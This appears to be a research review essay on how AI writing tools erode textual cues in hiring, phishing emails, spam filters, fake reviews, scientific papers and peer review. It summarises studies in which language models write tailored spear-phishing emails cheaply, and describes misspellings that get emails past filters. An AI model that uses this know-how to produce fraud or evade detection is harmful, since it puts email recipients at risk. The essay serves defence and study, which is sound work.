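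Automated grading may be less neutral. When the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it gave higher marks to those it had helped write, even though the researchers hadn't identified them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar preference, independent of the candidates' quality. Employers who screen applications with AI may therefore favor applicants because of which chatbot they used.

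### Where the studies agree and differ

Cui and colleagues found that weaker writers gained most, and so did the Tilburg researchers. Spence's condition gives reason to worry about this. Neither group found solid evidence that better letters got people more interviews.

The explanations differ between the two studies. On Freelancer.com, employers rewarded tailoring less once anyone could produce it. In the Dutch experiment, the tool didn't improve the parts of the letter that recruiters cared about. That limitation may not last, because the students used ChatGPT 3.5 and today's models write far better. If a model can now produce a convincing account of an applicant's motivation, recruiters may start to discount that section too.

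Galdin and Silbert's results and those of Cui and colleagues also support each other less than results from two studies normally would, because they come from the same website and partly from the same months. Their agreement shows that the drop in the value of tailoring does not depend on how it is measured, but it does not show that the drop would be as large elsewhere.

Freelancer.com also offers employers a long record of reviews. New graduates and freelancers looking for a first job have no such record. When employers rely more on past work and less on letters, newcomers lose one of the few ways they had to compete with established workers.

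### When AI makes applicants easier to judge

Help with writing does not always make applications less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which employers and startup investors tried to identify the experts among people who had written to them. Giving the writers access to ChatGPT made these judgments 4 to 9% less accurate overall, but more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

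*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* attributes the exception to ChatGPT helping experts in this group significantly more than non-experts, which made the two easier to tell apart. Experts probably had more to say that they couldn't express well in English.

An earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In 2021, before ChatGPT, they gave some job seekers on an online platform access to software that suggested corrections to their résumés. Most of these job seekers did not speak English as a first language. The software removed errors and made the text clearer, but it could not write a résumé for them. Employers hired more of the people who had the software and were no less satisfied with their work. If errors had been a good guide to ability, hiding them should have led to some disappointing hires.

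## Can the wording of a message still reveal a fraud?

Scam emails used to be full of mistakes, and organizations taught people to look for them. How well that advice still works depends partly on why fraudsters made those mistakes, since language models only help those who couldn't already write better.

### Why scam messages looked bad

In *Peering into the Phish Bowl*, Neil, Dawkins and colleagues (2023) counted the warning signs in 59 phishing emails that people at three American colleges and universities had reported to their IT offices. Fifty had spelling or grammar irregularities, about four each on average.

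This probably overstates how common errors were. The sample contains only emails that somebody noticed, as Neil and colleagues point out, and errors help people notice them. If half of all phishing emails had errors and people reported those six times as often as clean ones, 86% of reported emails would have errors, close to the 85% in this sample. The researchers also had no honest emails for comparison, so their count doesn't give a likelihood ratio.

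A count of errors also can't show whether they were deliberate. Many people believe they were. In *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, Reid (2019) told readers at the University of St Andrews that scammers normally make mistakes on purpose, to put off all but the most gullible. In The Independent, David S. Rose called the giveaways "completely deliberate and carefully calibrated" and cited a paper published by Microsoft. Many readers sent the same paper to Language Log, the linguistics blog that published *Error-laden phishing attempts*.

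Cormac Herley's 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* addresses why scammers tell implausible stories, which is a different question from why they misspell words.

### Herley's model

Herley considers a scam in which a stranger offers you a share of a fortune, then tries to get money out of you. The first email costs the scammer almost nothing per recipient. Most of the work begins when people reply, because the scammer has to correspond with each of them at length, and many back out before paying.

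Herley calls a person viable if the scammer would succeed in getting money from them. The share of viable people in the population is d, the net gain from each is G, and the cost of an attempt on anyone else is C. A scammer who pursues all N people can expect to make

N × [dG − (1 − d)C].

This is positive only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, for example, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

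In one of Herley's examples, the gain from a success (G) is nine times the cost of a failure (C), and one person in ten is viable. Pursuing everyone then only breaks even, because each success comes with nine failures. The scammer can do better by ranking people by how promising they look and pursuing only those near the top. He should stop when the next people on the list include only one viable person for every nine others, because beyond that point he loses money. If a random viable person outranks a random non-viable one 90% of the time, Herley calculates that he would pursue 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the rest.

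The table shows what this means for a population of 10,000, and what happens if viable people are ten times rarer. Profit is in multiples of C.

| | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1 in 10 viable** | | | |
| Pursue everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Be selective | 818 | 1,638 | 5,724 |
| **1 in 100 viable** | | | |
| Pursue everyone | 100 | 9,900 | −9,000 |
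| Be selective | 34 | 129 | 177 |

When victims are rare, the scammer has to be so cautious that he ignores two thirds of the people who would have paid. For the fortune scam, Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000, or even fewer, is a viable victim.

### How an implausible story can pay

The scammer can't see who is gullible, but a tale of stolen millions in West Africa leaves mostly gullible people to reply, because most others laugh and delete it. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Herley finds it odd that someone who lies about everything else wouldn't think to lie about the country. He argues that a less outlandish email would bring in more replies, including more from viable targets, but would make less profit.

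Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each victim is worth $1,000 to the scammer, and he can choose between two stories:

| | Replies | People who pay | Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs $2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible story | 1,000 | 20 | $400 | $18,040 |
| Implausible story | 100 | 10 | $8,200 | $9,820 |

A scammer who uses the implausible story loses ten victims, worth $10,000 in total, but avoids 890 wasted conversations. This pays off only if a wasted conversation costs the scammer more than about $11.

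So scammers have less reason to tell an implausible story as C falls. A language model that only wrote fluent first emails would not change C, but one that handled the later correspondence could reduce it a lot. If C fell to zero, the scammer would want to hear from everyone who might conceivably pay. Herley's model therefore predicts that automation will make scam stories more believable, though testing this would require measuring how the stories have changed.

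Herley recommends a defense in which volunteers known as scam-baiters pose as victims to waste scammers' time. This lowers the share of replies that lead to money, and in Herley's model even a modest drop can hurt a scammer badly when victims are already rare. The drop would hurt much less if a machine wrote the scammer's messages.

### Were the typos deliberate?

Herley doesn't discuss spelling. He rejects the idea that the scammers are stupid, partly because the scam takes "mastery of a language that is non-native for a majority of Nigerians". That is hard to reconcile with the popular version of his argument, in which the scammers write bad English on purpose.

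His model could be extended to typos. If people who eventually pay are less put off by typos than other people are, typos would help to filter the replies. But they would probably be a poor filter, because someone who overlooks a typo may just be reading quickly or in a second language, whereas someone who believes in the secret fortune has already shown that they are gullible.

The argument is even weaker for phishing, which Reid was writing about. When an email links to a fake login page, a skeptic who clicks and then leaves costs the fraudster almost nothing. With C that low, the fraudster has little reason to drive anyone away.

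Lack of skill or care is a simpler explanation for most of these errors. The phishing email that Language Log discussed was full of punctuation errors, and its link led to a form that did not exist. A fraudster who was carefully selecting victims would presumably have checked that the link worked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) states that many earlier phishing emails lacked correct language and grammar, and that writing good ones by hand took time and an understanding of the target's native language.

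A few scammers may still have added errors on purpose. Showing that they did would take evidence from the scammers themselves, such as drafts in which they added mistakes or tests of which version earned more money.

### Small experiments on people

If most errors came from a lack of skill, fraudsters can now easily remove them. Several research teams have sent people simulated phishing emails and recorded who clicked, which helps show how much fraudsters gain by doing so.

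Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested 101 people recruited mainly through universities. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. The participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know the researchers would record their clicks. A journal published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

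| Group | What people received | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | A reworked spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, based on an automated web search | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with some human intervention | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. The gap between the control and the other groups is too wide to be due to chance. But the tie between AI and human experts is much less certain, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

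The jump from 12% to 54% also can't be credited simply to better prose, because the control email differed from the others in its subject and in how well it suited the reader, as well as in how it was written. The human experts' result suggests that suiting the reader matters a great deal. The experts sent the same text to everyone in their group, knowing little more than that these people were students or researchers, and it did as well as emails based on individual web searches.

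In 2023 Heiding had led a similar experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, with 112 people. Generic phishing emails got click rates of 19 to 28%, emails from GPT-4 got 30 to 44%, and emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion guidelines got 69 to 79%. Heiding and colleagues take the later tie as a sign that AI has caught up with human experts. That may be right, but the two studies used different people and different emails, and part of the gap closed because the human experts' emails got a lower click rate the second time.

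The 2023 participants also explained why they had clicked or held back, and they often disagreed about whether the same cue made the email suspicious or trustworthy.

### A test on 7,700 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular security training. They searched the web for each of 7,741 staff email addresses and found public information linked to about half of them. Of this group, they sent 100 randomly chosen people an email tailored by a human researcher and 3,310 others an email tailored automatically by language models. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a survey invitation written by a model or a fake password reset adapted from an earlier university training exercise.

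Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring with AI nearly tripled the click rate, from about 4% to 10%. However, everyone without public information got a generic email, so this comparison mixes the effect of tailoring with any difference between people who have a public profile and people who don't. To separate the two, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The last column below includes only people with public information. All the rates below are shares of delivered emails, which raises the AI figure from 10.0% to 10.4%.

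| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% | 4.9% |

In the fairer comparison, AI tailoring still raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Each tailored email cost about 3 cents and took about 45 seconds of computing, while the human researcher spent seven minutes on each.

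Herley's condition shows why the price of an email matters. Suppose a victim is worth $100 and the email is the only cost. At 3 cents an email, writing to everyone pays if more than about 3 people in 10,000 are viable. If each email instead takes seven minutes of a skilled person's time, costing $3.50, the threshold is about 340 in 10,000. Tailored fraud used to make sense mainly against a few valuable targets, but at 3 cents an email it can make sense against a whole staff directory.

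### Fluency or relevance?

The two generic emails did about equally well, differing by 0.4 percentage points across all recipients, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Czybik and colleagues also describe other large tests with similar results. In one, Bethany and colleagues found that AI-written phishing could match human-written phishing among more than 9,000 people at a university.

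This suggests that having a model write the email doesn't in itself make people more likely to click. It doesn't quite show that fluency is worthless to a fraudster. The human-written email came from a professional training exercise, so both emails were probably fluent, and they also differed in subject. The cleanest test would send the same email with and without errors to people chosen at random, and none of these experiments did that. Witchel and colleagues found that misspellings moderately lowered trust in health advice, which gives some reason to expect that a fraudster gains a little by removing them.

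Once an email is fluent, what it is about seems to matter more than who or what wrote it. The strongest evidence is that tailored emails written by a researcher got more than twice as many clicks as those written by models, although both used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders. One person wrote all 100 emails by hand, so the result partly reflects that person's skill. The models were also small enough for the team to run on its own hardware, and today's best models would probably do better.

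More information about the target did not always make the emails more effective. People with the longest AI-generated profiles clicked on 6.3% of tailored emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues found that with more material, the models paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts about the person. The researchers think this made the emails less convincing, but the differences they measured between the emails were small, so I would treat that explanation as tentative. Alternatively, people with long public profiles may get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

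The success of a phishing email can vary widely for reasons unrelated to spelling. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) sent 12 versions of a phishing email to 7,044 staff accounts at a German hospital. They varied ten features, including the subject, the greeting and the time of sending, but not spelling. Between 18% and 40% of recipients used the fake login form, depending on the version. No single feature raised that share by more than 6.7 percentage points across the staff as a whole, so none of them explains the range on its own.

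That study also helps in judging experiments that count only clicks. About 31% of the hospital staff clicked, and 26% went on to use the login form. Counting only clicks therefore overstates the danger, but not by much in this case.

Click rates are harder to compare across studies. The Braunschweig staff had received a warning and training materials a week before the first emails went out, while Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails from a study. These differences could account for much of the gap between 10% and 54%.

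### When details give a fraud away

If relevance makes a fraudulent email convincing, a detail that doesn't fit may expose it. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers for their job title, their responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o wrote eight phishing emails for each person, some using more of this information than others. The participants, who knew all the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

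| Information used | Average rating, out of 100 | Would open the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The extra detail helped only modestly, and sometimes it made people suspicious. Participants commented 329 times on how well an email fitted their work, 220 times as a reason to believe it and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. One participant doubted an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which they didn't use, and another because it referred to an events team that their workplace didn't have. Participants also distrusted vague details and requests that would normally arrive by phone or chat.

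A fraudulent email may contain a wrong detail, such as a reference to an events team that the workplace doesn't have. Unlike a misspelling, this error is noticeable only to someone who knows the workplace. It isn't a surface cue, because the reader has to check what the email says. New employees are less protected because they may not know which teams exist.

Comments about style were more evenly split, with 152 in favor of an email and 174 against. Some people liked a casual tone because their colleagues wrote that way, while others distrusted stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well".

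These are reasons people gave in a survey, and they may act differently with a full inbox. Francia and colleagues also didn't show them any genuine emails. Real colleagues get details wrong and use stock phrases too, so we can't tell from the study how well either cue separates fraud from honest mail. The researchers gave the model accurate information supplied by the participants, including a coworker's name, and a fraudster might not be able to find such information.

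### How official advice has changed

British officials were cautious about warning signs even before ChatGPT. In 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Phishing attacks*, a leaflet for the public, that spotting a phishing email was "becoming increasingly difficult". It suggested looking at the sender's address, the quality of the design, and whether the email used the recipient's name or made threats.

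The UK government's current anti-fraud campaign, Stop! Think Fraud, still includes spelling and grammar mistakes in its checklist for spotting phishing emails, with the caveat that these emails "are getting more sophisticated than they used to be". Its guide *How to spot a phishing email* also says that AI is making fake emails more convincing all the time.

It makes sense to keep spelling on the list, because a misspelling in an email from your bank is still suspicious. But the caveat is too indirect about the danger of trusting clean prose, and a plain statement that good spelling proves nothing would be more useful.

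The advice about names has the same weakness. Both the leaflet and the checklist treat an impersonal greeting as a warning sign, and Neil and colleagues found generic greetings in 80% of their reported phishing emails. But if a fraudster can look you up and write to you personally for 3 cents, an email that uses your name and mentions your work deserves little extra trust. Both sources also recommend contacting the organization directly, a check that doesn't depend on how the email is written.

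## Did automated filters depend on the same cues?

Filters remove many phishing emails before anyone reads them. Filters that analyze text learn their cues from examples, and those cues may not be the ones people notice.

### How a filter turns words into a score

A simple text filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, set out the formula for a common method called logistic regression:

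z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

probability of phishing = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x measures how prominent a word is in the email, each w is that word's weight, and b is a starting value. The second line turns the total into a probability, and the filter typically flags any email at 50% or above.

Training software sets the weights. It goes through thousands of emails that people have labeled as phishing or legitimate, and adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A word that is more common in one group can gain a weight even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

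Suppose, with invented weights, that b is −1.5, "verify" adds 1.2 and "account" adds 1.0. An email with both words gets a total of 0.7, or a 67% probability, and the filter flags it. If the fraudster types "acount" instead, the result depends on the training examples. If the misspelling appeared often in phishing examples, the filter might give it a weight of 2.0, which raises the probability to 85%. The filter gives the misspelling no weight if it never appeared in training, so the probability falls to 43% and the email gets through.

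An error that puts off a human reader can therefore help an email past a filter. This gives fraudsters a possible reason for deliberate typos other than finding gullible victims. Kulal and colleagues tested the idea with software that altered phishing emails, for example by writing "acc0unt" for "account", until a filter accepted them. One method fooled a logistic regression filter in 97% of attempts. Ordinary text cleaning exposed only 16% of the emails that had got through. A version of the filter that also corrected spelling and separated joined words caught 94% of them.

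### Did filters need the errors?

Some earlier filters looked directly for bad English. Kulal and colleagues describe one that checked sentences for grammar and syntax errors and was 97% accurate. Park and Taylor compared the subjects and objects of verbs in phishing and legitimate emails, but this helped only with certain verbs. A filter that looks only for errors will miss phishing emails written in fluent English.

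Filters that use vocabulary depend much less on errors. Kulal and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and small words such as "the" from their emails. Their best filter represented each email as an average of its words' meanings, ignoring word order. This left very little grammar for the filter to use. It caught 98.8% of phishing emails with the original spelling and 99.4% when the researchers corrected the spelling before training and testing.

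The filter may have relied partly on subject matter. The phishing emails came from an online archive, and the legitimate ones came from staff at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Software can separate these two groups by learning what Enron's staff wrote about, without learning much about fraud.

A test on later emails supports this suspicion. The filter with corrected spelling still caught 93% of the phishing, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5.5% of legitimate emails, up from about 0.1%. Those legitimate emails were also from Enron, sent in 2001 and 2002. The training emails ran to the middle of 2001, so the filter wrongly flagged more of the same company's mail soon afterwards.

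### Filters and model-written emails

In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained filters on real emails and tested them on emails generated by language models, including paraphrases of real ones. They then trained and tested the filters on a mixture of real and generated emails. The table shows the accuracy of four of the filters.

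| Filter | Trained and tested on real emails | Trained on real, tested on generated | Trained and tested on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network | 87.0% | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| The team's compact filter | 97.6% | 89.6% | 97.0% |
| MobileBERT | 98.9% | 91.8% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 99.3% | 92.8% | 98.8% |

For the compact filter, the lost 6 to 8 points seem to have come from wrongly flagging legitimate emails, not from missing frauds. It missed 1.7% of the generated phishing emails, compared with 2.8% of the real ones. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of legitimate emails in the generated set, up from about 2%. It may have learned what ordinary office mail looked like and treated anything different as suspicious, including mail from honest senders.

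Training on both kinds of email restored most or all of the accuracy. Training only on generated emails worked badly, with the simple network missing 55% of real phishing. Eskandarian and colleagues did not follow the retrained filters over time, so the test does not show how long the improvement would last.

In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten existing filters without retraining them, scoring each on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nine scored lower on model-written phishing than on human-written phishing, and the best filter's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two kinds of message came from different collections, so other differences between them may explain part of the fall.

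Two of their comparisons avoid that problem. In one, they reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in different ways. The best filter scored 0.74 when the rewording mostly swapped in synonyms, but 0.46 when a language model rewrote the messages more freely. In the other, they gave different models the same instructions for writing the messages. The same filter caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while another filter caught 87.8%. Retraining on one model's emails may therefore give little protection against another's.

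Chen and colleagues also compared the phishing messages that the best commercial filter missed with those it caught, using only messages that the best academic filter had caught. The missed messages were less likely to convey urgency, by 23 to 41 percentage points depending on the model that wrote them, and less likely to mention logging in or an account, by 17 to 34 points. Both groups were about equally likely to sound conversational. The commercial filter seems to have missed messages because the request was less explicit rather than because the style was smoother.

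This may explain why Kulal and colleagues found no loss. They tested their filters on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. Without spelling correction, the filters based on word meanings caught 93 to 100% of these, compared with 81 to 91% of ordinary phishing from 2015 onwards. But the researchers had told the models to impersonate well-known brands and include misleading links, and had discarded about 200 other emails, many of which didn't convincingly resemble phishing. The remaining emails were fluent but probably still used the vocabulary that filters detect.

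### What a filter can check besides the prose

A mail service can check more than the text, including where a link leads, whether the sender's domain authorized the message, and whether the sender has written to the recipient before. However well the message is written, a new address still has no history, and a fake login page still isn't the bank's.

Fraudsters can still get around these checks by writing from a coworker's hacked account or by putting a link inside a QR code. Chen and colleagues point out that the code hides the address from direct inspection.

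Fraudsters also have to ask for something eventually, such as a password or a payment. Rewording can obscure that request from a filter, but a fraudster who removes it gains nothing. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a filter by Nahmias and colleagues that used language models to answer questions about the persuasive tactics in each email. The team had trained it only on older phishing and legitimate emails, yet one version caught 96% of the phishing in a test with 333 model-written spear phishing emails. That set is small, but the result suggests that an email's purpose is a more durable cue than its wording.

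### Fake reviews with real-looking mistakes

Mistakes can make a product review look more genuine. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found misspellings in more than half of 1,000 Amazon reviews, so a shopper might reasonably suspect that a flawless review came from a machine.

The researchers therefore told ChatGPT o1 to make mistakes, about five for every ten reviews. They asked for more in two- and three-star reviews, where real customers make the most. The 25 generated reviews in their experiment averaged 0.76 mistakes each, and the 25 real ones averaged 1.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

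They then asked 288 British adults to judge which reviews were real. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They called 35.8% of the generated reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. They were also more likely to call a real review fake if it gave a high star rating.

Seven chatbots did no better, with accuracies from 36% to 50%. One of them, Grok-3, labelled every review real. The researchers asked general-purpose models to judge the reviews, so the result doesn't show how well a purpose-built filter would do. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people struggled to spot generated reviews but a specially trained model did well. They also cite studies suggesting that such detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

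Everyone saw reviews generated from the same instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the mistakes helped. But it shows how easily a fraudster can imitate this cue, which becomes useless once fake reviews contain mistakes as often as real ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy ways to verify that reviewers bought the product.

### Tortured phrases in scientific papers

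Scientific publishing provides the clearest case of software creating a cue that later software removed. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, noticed papers that used "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "colossal information" for "big data". Typically, each word of a technical term had been replaced with a synonym, although the term only makes sense as a whole.

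The researchers found free websites that rewrote text in this way, and believed that some authors had used them to pad their manuscripts. Paraphrasing can hide copied passages from plagiarism software, which looks for matching text, but here it left evidence that another automated check could use.

Tortured phrases were much stronger evidence than misspellings. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) stresses that they do not come from writing in a second language. A researcher with poor English still reads and cites papers that use the standard terms, and has little reason to invent strange substitutes. Honest papers should therefore contain very few tortured phrases, which makes the likelihood ratio high.

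In May 2021 Cabanac and colleagues searched the literature for 30 such phrases. *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, which may mean that nobody was reviewing the papers properly.

Cabanac later built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches about 130 million publications every week. Its list had grown to more than 7,000 suspect expressions by the time Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. People check the results because some of the phrases have innocent uses. "Enormous information" can be ordinary English, and a paper about tortured phrases will quote them.

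Swart and Cabanac (2024), in *Year after year*, reported that the screener had flagged more than 12,000 articles. One tortured phrase on the list is "glucose bigotry", meaning glucose intolerance. They examined 3,848 conference papers from 2008 to 2023 that each contained at least five tortured phrases, and found 172 conference series that had published such papers in more than one edition, including one with 82 of them over six years. According to Cabanac, in *Problematic Paper Screener*, the tool has helped bring about more than 1,000 retractions, and some publishers now use it to check papers before publication.

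The screener can find only phrases that somebody has already listed. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested ways to find new ones automatically. The best method found 87% of the tortured phrases, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were legitimate, so experts still had to check them.

A better list of phrases won't catch fluent paraphrasing. A current language model can reword a copied paragraph about random forests, a standard machine learning method, without changing the name to "arbitrary timberland". The paragraph can then pass both the plagiarism check and the phrase screen.

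IRIT, the computer science institute in Toulouse where Cabanac works, was still updating the screener's results in June 2026. The screener searches old papers as well as new ones, so its total can keep rising after authors stop using the software that produced the phrases. Counts by year of publication would better show how fast the phrases are disappearing, but even a steep fall wouldn't show that fewer people were copying.

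Newer writing tools leave different traces. The screener now also looks for chatbot text that authors forgot to delete, and *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that certain words became much more common in abstracts in 2023 and 2024. A careful author can remove both the leftover text and these words, but it is harder to disguise who wrote a paper and what it cites. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) looks for researchers whose records fit the profile of someone buying authorship, and compares the results with other warning signs, including citations of other problematic papers.

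## Does good writing still tell a reviewer anything about a paper?

Most journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. Reviewers are supposed to judge what the work establishes, but they have to learn that from how the paper presents it. Good presentation may influence them whether or not it predicts good research.

### The same papers, better written

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested how writing affects economists' judgments of a paper by showing them original and edited versions of the same papers. They collected 30 papers from doctoral students in New Zealand, most of whom did not speak English as a first language. Professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. They made the structure easier to follow, cut unnecessary words and hedges, and replaced words such as "utilize"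 with simpler ones such as "use". The students checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that some had been edited. Editing raised the papers' overall quality rating by 0.20 standard deviations. It also raised the economists' stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference from 59% to 67%, and their estimate of its chance of appearing in a good journal from 33% to 37%. They seemed less likely to reject edited papers without sending them to reviewers, but that difference could be due to chance.

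The research was the same in both versions, so the writing clearly influenced the economists, but it may not have misled them. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and a separate group of writing experts judged the key message easier to find in the edited versions. Some economists may have noticed a real contribution that they would have missed in the original.

If editing only made merit easier to see, it should help strong papers and hurt weak ones, whose flaws would also be easier to see. Feld and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no independent measure of which papers were strong. The badly written papers seemed to gain more than the well-written ones, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

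An earlier experiment found the opposite. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the versions that were easier to read. Feld and colleagues point out that their study is larger and that attitudes to plain writing have changed since. The kind of writing that impresses a reviewer may depend on the period and the field.

### A reversal in 2.1 million preprints

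Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined how writing relates to a paper's later success. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review, dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (fields such as physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences).

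To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten versions, then looked for the rewritten versions' pattern of word use in later abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

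Among preprints with no detected AI use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to be. This reversal appeared in all three repositories, and also when the researchers measured only word length or promotional language.

A reviewer often can't tell which papers had help from AI, so what matters in practice is how well the cue works in the combined pile. Some invented numbers show how it can stop working:

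| | Complex abstracts published | Plain abstracts published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 250 of 500 (50%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| AI help | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Combined | 490 of 1,300 (38%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |

In this example, complexity is predictive within each group but has almost no predictive value when the groups are combined. The balance between the groups also shifts as more authors use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted it went on to post 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who hadn't, depending on the repository.

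Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, partly because a preprint posted that spring had only a few months to get through peer review. The researchers therefore checked their result on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public, and found the same reversal in the reviewers' scores.

The study doesn't show that AI made any paper worse, because authors with weak results may be more inclined to use it. The detector analyzed only abstracts, and it probably missed authors who heavily edited what the AI wrote. Models also write better now than they did when these papers were written.

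Publication and review scores both depend on people who have read the prose. If reviewers disliked ChatGPT's style, that could produce the reversal even if the research were just as good.

The reversal is also hard to reconcile with one of the study's conclusions, that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Papers with AI-generated language did worse in review as their language became more complex, but they should have done well if it had disguised their weaknesses from reviewers. People who read preprints before review may have been easier to impress, but the study did not measure their opinions.

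### Rejections at a management journal

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,957 papers submitted since January 2021 to *Organization Science*, the management research journal they edit. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so AI-assisted papers accounted for the whole increase. Abstracts also became much harder to read between January 2021 and January 2026, by 1.28 standard deviations on the standard readability formula.

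The editors used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to score each abstract from 0 to 100%. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. A higher reading ease score means the text is easier to read.

| AI score | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Average reading ease (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
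| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

The total rejection rates are much closer, at 84.6% for the lowest scores and 87.1% for the highest. But about a tenth of the highest-scoring papers had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were recent and still under review. Among papers with either outcome, the journal invited 12% of the lowest-scoring group to revise and only 3.5% of the highest-scoring group.

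Difficult prose explains perhaps 3 or 4 points of this 26-point gap. The editors estimate that abstracts one standard deviation harder to read are rejected without review 2 or 3 percentage points more often. The most heavily AI-written abstracts were about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those with the lowest scores.

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that the editors handling these papers were reacting to weak research and probably hadn't noticed that AI had written the text. Weak research is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't test what the editors noticed. An editor who recognized a chatbot's style might have rejected a paper partly for that reason.

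### Sophisticated or badly written?

Kusumegi and colleagues treat hard-to-read text as a traditional sign of quality, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. Yet both rely on the same formula, called Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Kusumegi and colleagues reverse the sign of this formula's score and call the result complexity. Both teams found that AI-assisted abstracts were harder to read by the formula, though they describe this in different terms. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in proposals for US federal research grants.

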